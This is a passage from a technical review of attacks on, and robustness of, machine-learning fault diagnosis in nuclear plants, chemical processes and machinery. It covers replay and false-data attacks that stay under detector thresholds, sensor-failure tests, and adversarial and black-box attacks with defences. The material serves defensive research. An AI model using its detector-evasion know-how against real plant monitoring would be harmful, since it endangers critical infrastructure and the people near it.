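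D < ‖ΔX(t)‖ ≤ H, for some time t

In words, the false data have moved far enough from the truth to set off the detector but not yet far enough to cause damage. Dahm and colleagues make an exception for sudden jumps, such as a falsified scram, where the deviation crosses the detection and damage limits at once and the detector can at best raise an alarm quickly.

The definition is only useful if D is smaller than H. Suppose the residual of one signal has a standard deviation of 1 unit. A threshold at 3.3 units gives the 0.1% false-alarm rate used earlier, and if harm begins at 5 units, the defender can catch deviations between 3.3 and 5 units before they do harm. If the noise doubles, the threshold for the same false-alarm rate rises to 6.6 units, which is above the point where harm begins. A deviation of 6 units then does harm but has less than a 40% chance of raising an alarm at any given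 reading, and any deviation large enough to be caught reliably is also large enough to do harm.

When the band is empty, lowering the threshold reopens it but causes more false alarms. Averaging four readings with independent noise halves the spread and brings D back to 3.3, but takes four times as long. The plant's designers can also raise H by making sure that no important action depends on that signal alone. If none of these is possible, detection cannot prevent the harm, and the plant has to rely on keeping the attacker away from the data or on safety systems that do not use that data.

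The definition does not include time. A slowly growing deviation always passes through the band, so the attack counts as detected even if a slow detector raises the alarm after the damage. Operators need the deviation to stay in the band for longer than the detection delay plus their own response time. A deviation growing by 0.1 units a minute takes 17 minutes to go from 3.3 to 5. That might have been enough at Ginna, where the alarms agreed, but the crew at Palo Verde needed almost three hours to isolate the damaged steam generator.

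A replay attack can go undetected however far the false readings are from the true ones. ΔX measures that difference, but the detector does not have the true readings, so it compares the false ones with a prediction. If an attacker replays steady operation during a shutdown, ΔX is very large, yet under Mo and Sinopoli's conditions the residual soon looks normal. No value of D then guarantees detection. The band exists only if the prediction depends on something the attacker has not falsified. In *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) make the related criticism that the earlier method depends on the prediction of one critical signal and does not cover the case where the attacker replays that signal too.

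Evasion attacks cause the opposite problem by making H very small. Dahm and colleagues argue that false data too close to the truth to be detected would also be too close to do harm. That is reasonable for a person reading a gauge, but in the linear example a shift of 0.25 standard deviations per signal changes the diagnosis, which may be enough to do harm if operators act on it.

Whether a detector would catch this shift depends on how well it predicts the signals. With 20 signals and one reading of each, a threshold of 45 gives 0.1% false alarms. If the detector uses only each signal's usual range, the residuals vary as much as the signals themselves, and the shift raises the average of g only from 20 to 21.25, too little to be noticed. If it predicts each signal to within 0.1 standard deviations, and the false data do not corrupt the prediction, the same shift is 2.5 times the normal residual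 in every signal, and the average of g rises to 145. A good predictor can therefore reopen a band that the classifier's sensitivity had closed. An adaptive attacker would respond by choosing shifts that preserve the relations between signals that the predictor uses, so the outcome would again depend on how many believable changes exist.

Control engineers also use a measure based on the plant's true state instead of its readings. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) calls it attack capability, meaning how far an attack can push that state without raising an alarm, or without raising the alarm rate. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) likewise compares detectors by the damage an attack can do while no alarm sounds. This seems the better test for nuclear diagnosis. A detector is good enough against a class of attack if the largest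 displacement that raises no alarm is harmless, but if that displacement is harmful, a high detection rate on sample attacks offers little reassurance.

### Where a real reactor departs from the theory

Vasili and colleagues point out that the studies by Mo and Sinopoli and by Zhao and Smidts both assume linearised models, uncorrelated Gaussian noise and stationary signals, and demonstrate the method on synthetic data. A reactor departs from all of these assumptions, but the differences do not always help the attacker.

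Linear models are accurate near one operating point, but a reactor's response changes with power level and fuel burnup, and valves reach their stops. When the model is inaccurate, the residual no longer averages zero, even though every reading is genuine. If a transient makes the prediction for one sensor wrong by two standard deviations, the average of g for a single reading rises from 1 to 5. Engineers can raise the threshold or suspend the detector during transients, but that is when operators most need to trust the readings.

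*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives conditions under which a watermark detector for a nonlinear system produces no false alarms and misses no replay for the length of one recording. The guarantee requires the watermark's effect to stay large enough, but according to the paper, the difference between the estimated states at the times of recording and replay may cancel that effect.

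A steady state helps the attacker, so a plant that departs from it can be easier to defend. A recording of constant power looks plausible only while the operators expect constant power. During a planned reduction, the replayed signals would stay constant when they should fall, and anyone watching the control rods or the generator output would see the contradiction, unless those readings were also false. Dahm and colleagues cite load following, in which a plant adjusts its output to demand, as a mode that the steady-state theory does not represent. Plants that run at full power for months fit the theory better and are therefore more vulnerable to replayed signals.

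The chi-squared table gives a valid threshold only if the residuals follow bell curves of known width and are independent from one reading to the next. Data from the Purdue University reactor that Vasili and colleagues used contain outliers, missing values and differences between operators. Occasional large spikes cause more false alarms than the table predicts, and slowly varying errors make averaging less effective than in the examples above. Engineers therefore have to set thresholds from the plant's own records. When Ma and colleagues moved from simulation to real wind turbines, their method still ranked the cases usefully, but the threshold learned from simulated contrasts did not transfer to the turbines. After they reset it on normal turbine data, the method missed more of the attacks.

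Unlike the Kalman filter, a neural network does not need a linear model or steady conditions. But a learned detector has no known equivalent of the matrix M to calculate, and no table gives its false-alarm rate, so testing is the only way to find out how it behaves. The results cover only the attacks and operating conditions tested.

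## Experiments with noisy, drifting and missing sensor signals

Researchers usually report the accuracy of a fault-diagnosis model on clean, complete simulator data. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports that almost every published evaluation of such models for fusion experiments also assumes clean, complete signals, although recording systems sometimes start late and miss 10–16% of the signal history. Sensors in these experiments tend to fail when the plasma is most unstable, which is when a prediction matters most. Power reactors have different instruments, but an accident can expose them to unusual heat, steam and radiation. A few groups have therefore deliberately degraded the signals, without assuming an attacker, and measured how much accuracy remained.

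### One failed sensor

Choi and Lee (2020), in *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System*, ran one of the clearest of these tests. They used KAERI's Compact Nuclear Simulator, a simplified model of a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor, to generate 1,850 runs of nine accident types. A recurrent network, which reads signals step by step and retains information from earlier steps, received 41 signals for 15 minutes. They counted a diagnosis as correct only if the right accident kept the highest probability from 200 seconds until the end. The network correctly diagnosed all 453 undisturbed test runs.

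They then corrupted one sensor at a time from the first second of the run. The sensor either stuck at zero or drifted up or down at one of two rates. Accuracy fell to an average of 82.7% across 15,855 tests, which covered these five errors on each of seven sensors. For five of the sensors, accuracy fell by between 6 and 17 percentage points. For the other two, it fell to 69% and 60%, because the network relied on each to tell two similar accidents apart.

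The average is a fair summary of random failures if all seven sensors are equally likely to fail. An attacker can choose which sensor to spoof, so the 60% figure is more relevant to an attack. Even that figure comes from five crude errors, none designed to mislead this network.

Choi and Lee also tested two ways to compensate for a faulty sensor. A detector they had developed earlier gives each sensor a consistency score, close to 1 when the sensor is healthy, and the system discards any sensor that scores below 0.7. The first method gradually moves the discarded signal from its last good value towards its average and reduces the signal's influence on the network, which restored accuracy to 96.75%. The second estimates the missing signal from the remaining ones with random forests (large collections of decision trees) and restored accuracy to 100%. The remaining signals therefore held enough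 information to identify every accident, and the original network had failed because it depended too much on one channel.

Both repairs require the system to know which sensor to discard. There were 3,171 repair tests, exactly seven sensors times 453 runs, so the type of error apparently no longer mattered, and the tests may also have left out the detector's own mistakes. In the earlier work, the detector took 140 seconds on average to find a fault. Choi and Lee also allowed only one bad sensor at a time and left out operator actions, which would alter the signals in a real accident.

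A model with fewer inputs has less information left when one is missing. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes a digital twin for a sodium-cooled reactor that estimates the temperature at the centre of the fuel from three inputs. When one input went missing five seconds into a transient, the estimate began to fluctuate drastically ten seconds later.

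### Random noise

Noise usually affects every signal at once. In a 2024 workshop paper from Florida International University, *An Intelligent Hierarchical Framework for Efficient Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, Tonday Rodriguez, Perry and colleagues tested a two-stage design against noise. Their data came from PCTRAN, a reactor simulator for personal computers, and covered normal operation and 17 faults. A recurrent classifier first ranks these 18 conditions by probability. For each of the top five, an autoencoder trained only on that condition then reconstructs the signals, and the condition with the smallest reconstruction error becomes the diagnosis.

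On clean data, this two-stage design was slightly less accurate than a plain network (97.5% against about 99%), but it was more accurate on noisy data. At what the paper calls 3% noise, it kept 91–92% accuracy, about 40 points more than the plain network. At 26% noise, it stayed above 80%, while the plain network fell to 39%.

These percentages sound smaller than the noise really was. They give the increase in each signal's standard deviation once the noise is in it. Variances add, so noise that raises the standard deviation by 3% must itself have a standard deviation of

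√(1.03² − 1) ≈ 0.25

times the signal's own. By the same calculation, 26% noise is about three quarters as large as the signal's whole normal variation, which would be a very poor instrument.

Part of the two-stage design's advantage may come from its inputs, which were the last ten values of every signal, whereas the plain network received only the latest one. Averaging ten readings with independent noise cuts the noise by a factor of about three. The data for each fault also came from a single simulated run, cut into ten-reading windows that each share nine readings with the next, so some test windows may be nearly identical to training windows. The paper's descriptions of training also conflict. One passage describes models trained at five noise levels, but another describes a method that uses no noise in training. It is therefore unclear whether the models handled unfamiliar noise or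 noise already present in their training data.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which faults become harder to diagnose. At 3% noise, the model diagnosed some loss-of-coolant accidents as well as it had on clean data, but it began to confuse steam line breaks outside the containment building with a scenario involving a spark that could ignite hydrogen.

### Missing readings

In *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to restore corrupted sensor signals before using them for diagnosis. They simulated 356 loss-of-coolant accidents in the HPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor, and recorded 38 signals twice a second for 100 seconds. During training they added noise and blanked out up to 40% of the data. They blanked out the data in 20-second blocks because a failing instrument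 tends to drop out for a stretch of time rather than for single readings.

The autoencoder had to reproduce the clean, complete signals from what remained. An ordinary classifier then used the autoencoder's 128-number compressed version of the signals to predict whether the break was in a hot leg, which carries water from the reactor to a steam generator, or in a cold leg, which brings it back.

On disturbed data, four classifiers that used an autoencoder reached average F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.93. Three networks that took the disturbed signals directly scored only 0.60 to 0.66, not much better than guessing between two equally likely answers. The autoencoder also reduced the typical error in estimating the size of breaks 0.1 to 35.1 centimetres across, from 2.9–3.6 to 0.3–1.0.

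The paper gives no accuracy on clean data, so the effect of the disturbances on accuracy is unknown. The test set also contains the same 356 accidents as the training set, with fresh noise and new gaps. A model that had memorised those accidents could do well on this test, though Li and colleagues consider it fair because no disturbed input appears twice. The scores therefore show how well the model recognises familiar accidents from disturbed data, but not how well it would recognise new ones.

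*Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Production Based on Neural Normal Stochastic Process* (2025) reports an F1 score of 83.72% on data from a power generation system with 15% of the readings missing, better than five standard methods. According to the paper, filling the gaps before looking for anomalies can hide them. KAERI's signal-validation module carries the same risk. For instance, a denoising autoencoder trained only on loss-of-coolant accidents will tend to complete any damaged record so that it resembles one.

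### Slow drift

Gradual faults are especially hard to detect because they develop slowly and their early signs are faint (*MSQPSO-Optimized MSCC-CAE for Sensor Fault Detection and Localization in Small Modular Reactors*, 2026). Experiments on drift are also fewer and less convincing than those on noise.

*Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) tested a surrogate model of a heat exchanger. Adding the same offset to every input, up to 10% of the input range, raised the error of the worst-affected output by 11.4% and of the other three by less than 2%. Intermittent loss of inputs raised the worst error by 13.0%. These increases are relative to an already small error, so the model remained accurate. But an equal offset in every input is a mild test, because its effects can cancel, as they did in the linear example above. In one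 case the model's error fell slightly, which the paper could not explain.

Stefenon and Yow (2026) describe their method as robust to sensor drift in the full title of *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization*, but they write in the text that they did not try to model gradual drift. They simulated accidents at extreme severity in PCTRAN and pasted some of the readings into records of normal operation. Their network had to distinguish these records from unaltered ones. In the main comparison, which used five signals, accuracy was between 93% and 98%, but the data sets contained only 10 to 30 samples. With 30 samples, naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, did equally well. A large contradiction between one signal and the rest is evidently easy to detect, but drift starts with a contradiction too small to notice, so this experiment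 provides little evidence about drift.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), from outside the nuclear field, offers a better template. Its test puts noise, drift, stuck readings and gaps into a model's input one at a time and scores the model's forecasts against the true future values of the process. Since those values never change, any rise in error comes from the sensor fault. The test also reports each model's worst result, because a good average can hide a weakness to one fault, such as stuck readings. Among the nuclear experiments, Choi and Lee's comes closest to this design.

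### From simulator to plant

Every accident in the nuclear experiments above was simulated. Adding noise makes simulated data look more realistic, but it only scatters readings around the simulated value and does not correct the simulator's systematic errors. For instance, a simulated water level may fall faster than the real one in every run, and a classifier may learn that speed as a sign of a particular accident.

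Researchers lack accident data from real plants, so they have used a second simulator in place of the plant. Lee and Kim (2022), in *Concept of Robust AI with Meta-Learning for Accident Diagnosis*, trained models on the Compact Nuclear Simulator and tested them on a PCTRAN model of the APR1400, a different and larger reactor. They argue that a simulator and a plant differ in exact values but show nearly the same trends, since pressure rises or falls in the same accidents in both.

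Their model therefore receives pictures of trends. Each picture contains 15 small graphs that show how far each signal has moved from its steady value over the past two minutes. A prototypical network, a method from meta-learning (training a model to extract features that carry over to new tasks from few examples), converts each picture into a short list of numbers g(x). Averaging these lists over the training examples of accident k gives that accident's prototype, cₖ. The diagnosis is the accident whose prototype is nearest:

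k* = the k that minimises ‖g(x) − cₖ‖²

An ordinary deep network was more accurate than the prototypical network on the training simulator, at 99.78% against 96.00%. On the second simulator, the ordinary network failed on most cases except loss-of-coolant accidents. A network that labelled almost every case a loss-of-coolant accident would produce the same pattern, so its success on those accidents may mean little. The prototypical network correctly diagnosed normal operation, all ten loss-of-coolant accidents and all ten tube ruptures. It also diagnosed steam line breaks outside the containment but failed on those inside it.

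Near-perfect accuracy on one simulator does not guarantee even moderate accuracy on another. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from meta-learning, because much of it may have come from the trend pictures, which remove the absolute values that differ between the two plants. Two simulators can also share simplifications that no real plant has. The test set was small, with one normal run and ten runs of each accident.

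### Recognising an unfamiliar case

A simulator error, a failed sensor or a new kind of accident can produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Open-set recognition lets a classifier label such an input as unknown. In *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) tested one such method, OpenMax, at KAERI.

OpenMax works on the scores vₙ that a trained network computes for each known accident just before the softmax step. It first finds the average set of scores for each accident and how far correctly classified training examples lie from that average. It then fits a curve to the largest of these distances. For a new input, the curve gives a number ωₙ between 0 and 1, which is near 1 when the input lies unusually far from accident n. The method moves that share of each score to a new "unknown" category:

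v′ₙ = (1 − ωₙ) vₙ

v′₀ = Σₙ ωₙ vₙ

Suppose a network is trained to recognize two accidents and gives them scores of 6 and 1. Softmax alone would give the first a probability of 99.3%. If the input lies far from both averages, with ω values of 0.9 and 0.95, the two scores shrink to 0.6 and 0.05, and the unknown category receives a score of 6.35, which gives it a probability of 99.5%.

Kim and colleagues simulated loss-of-coolant accidents, tube ruptures and steam line breaks, again on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, and left one of the three out of the training data each time. For each case they built three networks that differed only in their activation function, the formula each node uses to transform its input. Seven of the nine networks flagged the unseen accident as unknown more than 99% of the time. The other two, both trained without steam line breaks, did so 89.38% and 37.77% of the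 time. The worst network mislabelled about six in ten steam line breaks as another accident, although it had scored 100% on the accident types it was trained on. Kim and colleagues could not explain why the activation function made such a difference.

These are also best-case results, because Kim and colleagues report the OpenMax setting that gave the highest average accuracy. This setting controls how many of the largest distances OpenMax uses, and a plant's engineers cannot tune it on an accident that nobody has foreseen. Kim and colleagues suggest leaving out known accidents in turn and using the setting that works best for those. This is sensible, but it assumes that an unforeseen accident will resemble the known ones.

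Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, cite a harder test by Aseeri that gave weaker results. It withheld whole families of accidents from a public set of PCTRAN data. The best method scored 0.884 on a scale where 1 means that every unfamiliar run gets a higher anomaly score than every familiar one, and 0.5 is chance.

Kim and colleagues want the model to answer "unknown" so that the operators can make the decision instead. This option gives no protection against false readings that closely imitate a known accident, because their scores lie close to that accident's average.

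### What a noise test implies about an attack

Failing a noise test is strong evidence that a model is vulnerable to attack. If random errors of a certain size mislead the model, an attacker who can alter the same signals by the same amount can mislead it too, at least by adding noise.

Passing a noise test is much weaker evidence. In the linear example above, a chosen shift in n inputs can move the model's score up to √n times as far as random noise of the same size. The Florida model reads 98 signals at ten moments, so n is 980 and the factor is about 31. This figure is only a rough guide because the model's network is not linear.

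Training on noise doesn't close the gap, because it pursues a different goal. It lowers the model's average loss J over random changes δ:

minimise E[J(θ, x + δ, y)]

Resisting an attacker requires a low loss for the worst change within the attacker's limit ε:

minimise max J(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Random noise almost never pushes inputs in the few dangerous directions, so those directions barely affect average performance. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training with random noise barely helped their digit classifier resist adversarial examples.

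Noise training can still have other benefits. Stefenon and Yow describe work by Lin and others in which it helped a network trained at a single power level to generalise. But Tonday Rodriguez and colleagues caution that a model trained on one level of noise may not cope with another. There is therefore little reason to expect noise training to protect against changes that an attacker chooses after studying the trained model.

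### When a degraded sensor and a spoofed one look alike

Ohemeng and Sheldon tested a chi-squared anomaly detector on both accidents and small sensor errors. The detector learned the normal pattern of 96 PCTRAN signals and, with its threshold set for about 1% false alarms, flagged 96.61% of accident samples. When they added a bounded drift of half a standard deviation to normal data, it flagged 1.5 ± 0.7% of the samples, which is not clearly above its measured false-alarm rate of 0.98%. A detector can therefore miss small false readings even if it catches most accidents, because accidents move many signals far from their normal values.

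The drift is presented as false data injection, but poor calibration could produce the same readings, so Ma and colleagues' observational-equivalence limit applies. An attacker can also imitate the other kinds of degradation by adding noise, freezing a value or silencing a channel.

Errors in several channels are more suspicious when together they point to a particular wrong accident, since independent faults would rarely do that. Even this pattern doesn't prove an attack, because sensors that share a power supply can fail together. A failure at the very start of an accident doesn't prove one either, because the fusion study found that sensors often fail then.

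An attacker who wants tampering to look like sensor wear has to keep to simple errors, but Choi and Lee's results show that these can be enough to harm the diagnosis. Discarding the bad channel is a reasonable first response whatever the cause. This stops a worn sensor from affecting the diagnosis further, but an attacker with wider access can then tamper with another channel.

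## Attack experiments on fault classifiers in chemical plants and machinery

Most attack experiments on fault classifiers come from outside the nuclear field and use a simulated chemical plant or the bearings and fans of rotating machines. The classifiers are the same kinds of network that nuclear researchers use, and many take similar multi-signal time series as input. Some of them were wrong half the time when an attacker chose the directions of the shifts in their inputs, although random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

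### The Tennessee Eastman Process

The Tennessee Eastman Process is a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. It is now a standard benchmark for fault diagnosis. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses it to test language models that name the fault in a simulated run. The simulation produces 52 signals, of which 41 are measurements and 11 are settings that the plant's controllers adjust. Its faults include the loss of a raw material, a sticking valve and a slow drift in the speed of the chemical reaction.

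*Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) follows the common practice of leaving out three of the original 20 faults because they cause no observable change in the signals' averages or variances. A classifier that must identify all 20 will therefore make mistakes even on clean data.

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, used an enlarged version with 28 faults and 100 simulated runs of each. They trained three networks, each taking as input the last 32 readings of all 52 signals, or 1,664 standardised numbers. The simplest, a multilayer perceptron, in which every input feeds every node of the next layer, was 88.7% accurate on clean data. A recurrent network reached 90.7%, and a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the time axis, reached 89.9%.

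Each network then faced six attacks. All six kept the change to every number within a limit ε, which ranged from 0.015 to 0.3 standard deviations:

- Random noise moved each number up or down by ε at the toss of a coin.
- The gradient-sign method took its single step in the most damaging direction.
- Projected gradient descent repeated that step many times in smaller moves.
- DeepFool moved step by step towards the nearest wrong diagnosis.
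- The Carlini and Wagner attack searched for a change that was both small and sufficient.
- The copy attack trained a substitute network on the target's inputs and outputs, then applied the gradient-sign method to the substitute.

Random noise and the copy attack are black-box, and the other four are white-box.

At ε = 0.015, random noise left all three networks at 89–90% accuracy, while the five deliberate attacks reduced accuracy to between 50% and 71%. At ε = 0.3, the attacks reduced it to between 14% and 46%. The copy attack did about as much damage as the white-box attacks, so keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection if an attacker can record its inputs and outputs.

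Slightly larger random noise also reduced accuracy, to 54% for the recurrent network and 55% for the convolutional network at ε = 0.06. Because independent errors should largely cancel, this suggests that the networks depended on very fine detail in the signals, which even modest noise wipes out.

The white-box results understate the worst case. On the perceptron, the one-step and repeated gradient attacks never pushed accuracy below 46%, while the copy attack lowered it to 31%. An attacker who knows the whole model could also use the copy attack, so the worst white-box accuracy is 31% or lower. The published accuracies for the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks on the unprotected perceptron are identical at all eleven sizes listed, which may be a copying error. Pozdnyakov and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show how often an attack hid a fault, caused a false alarm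 or made the classifier misidentify a real fault.

### Training against an attacker

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. Unlike training on random noise, it aims to lower the worst-case loss. Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022), in *RES-HD*, describe this as a minimax problem. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change that gives the current model the highest loss. In the outer problem, the developer adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In practice, the training program alternates between the two. It attacks a batch of examples, updates the weights so that the model classifies them correctly, and then attacks the updated model with the next batch. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the protection depends on the strength of the attack used in training.

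A linear model shows why adversarial training lowers accuracy. If an attacker can shift each signal by up to ε, the worst shift reduces the model's margin (the distance of its score from the point where the answer flips) by ε Σ|wᵢ|. Suppose a signal averages 0.2 standard deviations above normal in one accident and 0.2 below in another. A positive weight w on that signal adds 0.2w to the average margin, but an attacker with ε = 0.3 can subtract 0.3w. Training against this attacker pushes the weight towards zero, so the model loses weak but real evidence about which accident is occurring. Accuracy will fall most on benchmarks with many faint faults.

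The convolutional network's results fit this account. When Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained it on one-step attacks of a single size, 0.1, it kept its 90% accuracy on clean data but remained unprotected against attacks of 0.05 and 0.2. When they trained it on repeated-step attacks of many sizes up to 0.3, its clean accuracy fell to 77%, but all three networks trained this way kept at least 71% accuracy under all six attacks at every size.

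### What the other defences bought

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested four more defences and a mixture of two. An autoencoder cleaned the readings before they reached the classifier. Gradient regularisation added a penalty during training if the network's output changed quickly in the most damaging direction. Distillation trained a second network on the softened probabilities of the first. Quantisation rounded every reading to one of a fixed number of levels.

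The table shows the convolutional network's accuracy without an attack and under whichever of the six attacks lowered it most. No accuracy without an attack has been published for regularisation and distillation, so the first column gives their accuracy under the weakest random noise.

| Defence | No attack | Worst attack, ε = 0.06 | Worst attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 42% | 19% |
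| Adversarial training | 77% | 76% | 72% |
| Autoencoder | 77% | 74% | 53% |
| Quantisation (32 levels) | 82% | 54% | 29% |
| Gradient regularisation | about 79% | 50% | 5% |
| Distillation | about 91% | 41% | 23% |
| Adversarial training with quantisation (256 levels) | 89% | 68% | 42% |

Distillation can make a network look much more robust than it is. The distilled perceptron kept 88% accuracy against both gradient-sign attacks at ε = 0.3, but the copy attack reduced it to 31%, the same as without any defence. Distillation makes the network's outputs so extreme that the gradient almost vanishes, which blocks attacks that rely on that gradient. The network is still vulnerable, and an attacker can find its weaknesses by using a substitute network with a usable gradient.

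Quantisation has a similar problem. Suppose a signal spans 10 standard deviations and is rounded to 32 levels, spaced about 0.32 standard deviations apart. A shift of 0.03 usually disappears in the rounding, but about 9% of the time it moves the reading a full level, a jump of 0.32. The average shift over many readings is still 0.03, so in a linear model the total effect on the score hardly changes. Any benefit probably comes from retraining the network on coarse data, which stops it from using fine detail.

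The quantised convolutional network kept 81% accuracy against DeepFool at ε = 0.3 but only 29% against the simple one-step attack. This gap makes the DeepFool result doubtful evidence of robustness. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so DeepFool, which relies on gradients, may have failed to find effective perturbations.

In the mixture, their own proposed defence, Pozdnyakov and colleagues attack the training data with the one-step method, round the result, and train the network on it. Rounding removes part of the attack, so the network has an easier task and loses only one percentage point on clean data. They report good protection against most attacks except large repeated-step ones. That fits the results for the convolutional network but not for the perceptron, which the copy attack reduced to 55% at ε = 0.06. None of the six attacks was designed to defeat the mixture,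 so an attacker who adapted to it would probably do better.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. At ε = 0.06, the table implies that adversarial training reduces total mistakes only if an attacker alters more than about 28% of all windows. For the mixture, the break-even point is about 4%. Neither share is realistic over a plant's lifetime. But average accuracy is a poor guide, because an attacker would choose the moment of a real fault, when a single wrong diagnosis may matter more than thousands during normal operation.

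### Changing a single signal

Few attackers could alter all 52 signals. In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) limited the attacker to changing one. Their black-box attack uses only the classifier's output, trying one signal after another until a change within the limit alters the diagnosis.

They tested it on data from the Tennessee Eastman Process, covering 21 faults and normal operation, and on records of 1,941 steel plates with seven kinds of surface defect. On the chemical data, their deep network diagnosed 75.8% of clean samples correctly. Changing one signal by up to 10% of its scaled value made the network misdiagnose 36.5% of the samples it had previously got right, and changing it by up to 20% raised that share to 62.6%. Overall accuracy would fall to about 48% and 28%, respectively. Two older kinds of classifier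 were somewhat harder to mislead but correctly diagnosed fewer than 60% of the clean samples.

In the linear example with 20 equal weights, an attacker limited to one signal needed to shift it by five standard deviations. But real networks have very unequal weights, and some faults occupy only a thin slice of the possible readings. When Zhuo and colleagues plotted the network's decision boundaries for one fault, changing a single signal crossed into the regions of at least three other faults. The faults that were easiest to attack were generally those the classifier already confused on clean data.

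Two of the faults disturb the temperature of the reactor vessel's cooling water, one as a sudden step and the other as a random fluctuation. When a single signal could be changed to any value within its normal range, an average of almost 31 signals per step-fault sample were each enough to make the network report the fluctuation. The reverse mistake was harder to cause, and Zhuo and colleagues found many pairs with this kind of asymmetry. Running the same test on a nuclear classifier would show whether an attacker could more easily disguise a tube rupture as a loss-of-coolant accident or the reverse.

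Guarding a few critical channels therefore gives only partial protection. It helps because some signals have much more influence than others. For one fault, the loss was about ten times as sensitive to one signal as to another, and a plant's engineers can calculate this in advance and protect the most influential channels first. But for the worst pair of faults, guarding a handful of channels would leave more than twenty others exposed. The success rates are also for an attacker who can alter whichever signal works best at the time, and an attacker limited to a single instrument would succeed less often.

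A single false reading should be easy for a consistency check to catch, but Zhuo and colleagues did not test such a check. They measured how well an attack was hidden by how far the altered sample moved on a two- or three-dimensional plot of the data. In one case, they cut that distance from 0.11 to 0.007 by choosing signals that hardly affect the plot. The plot keeps only the strongest patterns in the data, so a change that barely shows on it lies mostly in directions the plot leaves out. The consistency check that Ma and colleagues analysed tests for changes outside the normal patterns, and may therefore detect an attack more easily when the attack is designed not to show on the plot.

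At the same L2 distance, the one-variable attack did about as well as projected gradient descent on the chemical data and better on the steel plates. Projected gradient descent could also have changed just one signal, so it must have missed better options. Attacks at the same L2 distance can also differ in how easy they are to detect. A distance that moves one signal by a given amount would move 52 signals by only about a seventh of that amount each, and an ordinary limit check is more likely to detect the single large change.

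Zhuo and colleagues defended against the attack with a narrower form of adversarial training, which alters only the half of the signals with the steepest gradients for each fault. It lowered the attack's success rate and raised clean accuracy by 0.63 percentage points on the chemical data, where ordinary training against the gradient-sign method did worse than no defence. However, it protected less well than the ordinary method against larger changes. Preparing for a limited attacker evidently sacrifices much less clean accuracy than preparing for one who can change every signal, but it relies on the real attacker being limited in the same way.

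### Vibration signals from bearings

Engineers diagnose rotating machines mainly from vibration. In a ball bearing, balls roll between an inner and an outer ring, and a small pit in any of these parts produces a recurring knock. Most researchers in this field use recordings from a test rig at Case Western Reserve University, in which the damage to the bearings was between 0.18 and 0.53 millimetres across.

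Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, attacked six networks that each diagnosed these recordings with more than 99% accuracy. The attacker had full knowledge of the models. When the goal was any wrong diagnosis, the one-step attack succeeded on average 66–98% of the time, depending on the network, and the repeated-step attack 92–100%. Forcing one particular wrong diagnosis was much harder on five of the networks, where the repeated-step attack succeeded at most 31% of the time, but on the sixth it succeeded 96.5% of the time. Chen and Yan also say that making a damaged bearing look healthy was harder than making one kind of damage look like another.

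They call the changes small, but those made by the repeated-step attack do not seem small by their own measure, which compares the energy of the original signal with that of the added disturbance. By the formula they print, the repeated-step disturbance carried between an eighth and a quarter of the signal's energy, while the one-step disturbance carried less than a thirtieth. The repeated-step attack therefore succeeded more often partly because it changed the signal much more.

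The sixth network lacked a normalisation layer, which rescales the data to a common average and spread. Adding one made the network more resistant to attack, and removing the layers from other networks made them less resistant. This protection is easy to add, but Chen and Yan tested it only against the same two attacks.

Later studies dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the model. Gungor and colleagues built their attacks on a substitute convolutional network and passed the altered signals to nine other models. The ratio of a model's accuracy before the attack to its accuracy after it averaged 1.42 for the best deep network and up to 2.77 for the worst. Hyperdimensional computing, which turns each input into a vector of 10,000 numbers and compares it with a stored vector for each fault, had the lowest ratios, 1.24 and 1.30 on two sets of recordings.

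That ranking may reflect each model's similarity to the substitute model more than its robustness. The most affected models contained convolutional layers like the substitute's, while hyperdimensional computing had the least in common with it. An attacker who used a hyperdimensional substitute might produce a different ranking.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, used knowledge of the machines to make attacks carry over between models. Each state of a bearing has its own characteristic mix of frequencies, whichever network classifies it. Ordinary attacks change the waveform enough to mislead the substitute model but don't add the frequencies of the wrong state. The new method also moves the signal's frequencies away from those of its true state and towards those of another. A group including some of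 the same researchers had taken a related approach with spectrograms, pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time, in *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems*.

The experiments tested every pairing of six networks as substitute and target, on the Case Western recordings and on new ones from Dongguk University in South Korea. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong diagnosis, the new method lowered the F1 score more than existing methods did, by about 13 percentage points on the first dataset and 19 on the second. The published scores, averaged over all 30 pairings, are about 0.78 and 0.57 after the new attack, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 after the most damaging earlier method on each dataset. These averages put the second gap nearer 15 points than 19.

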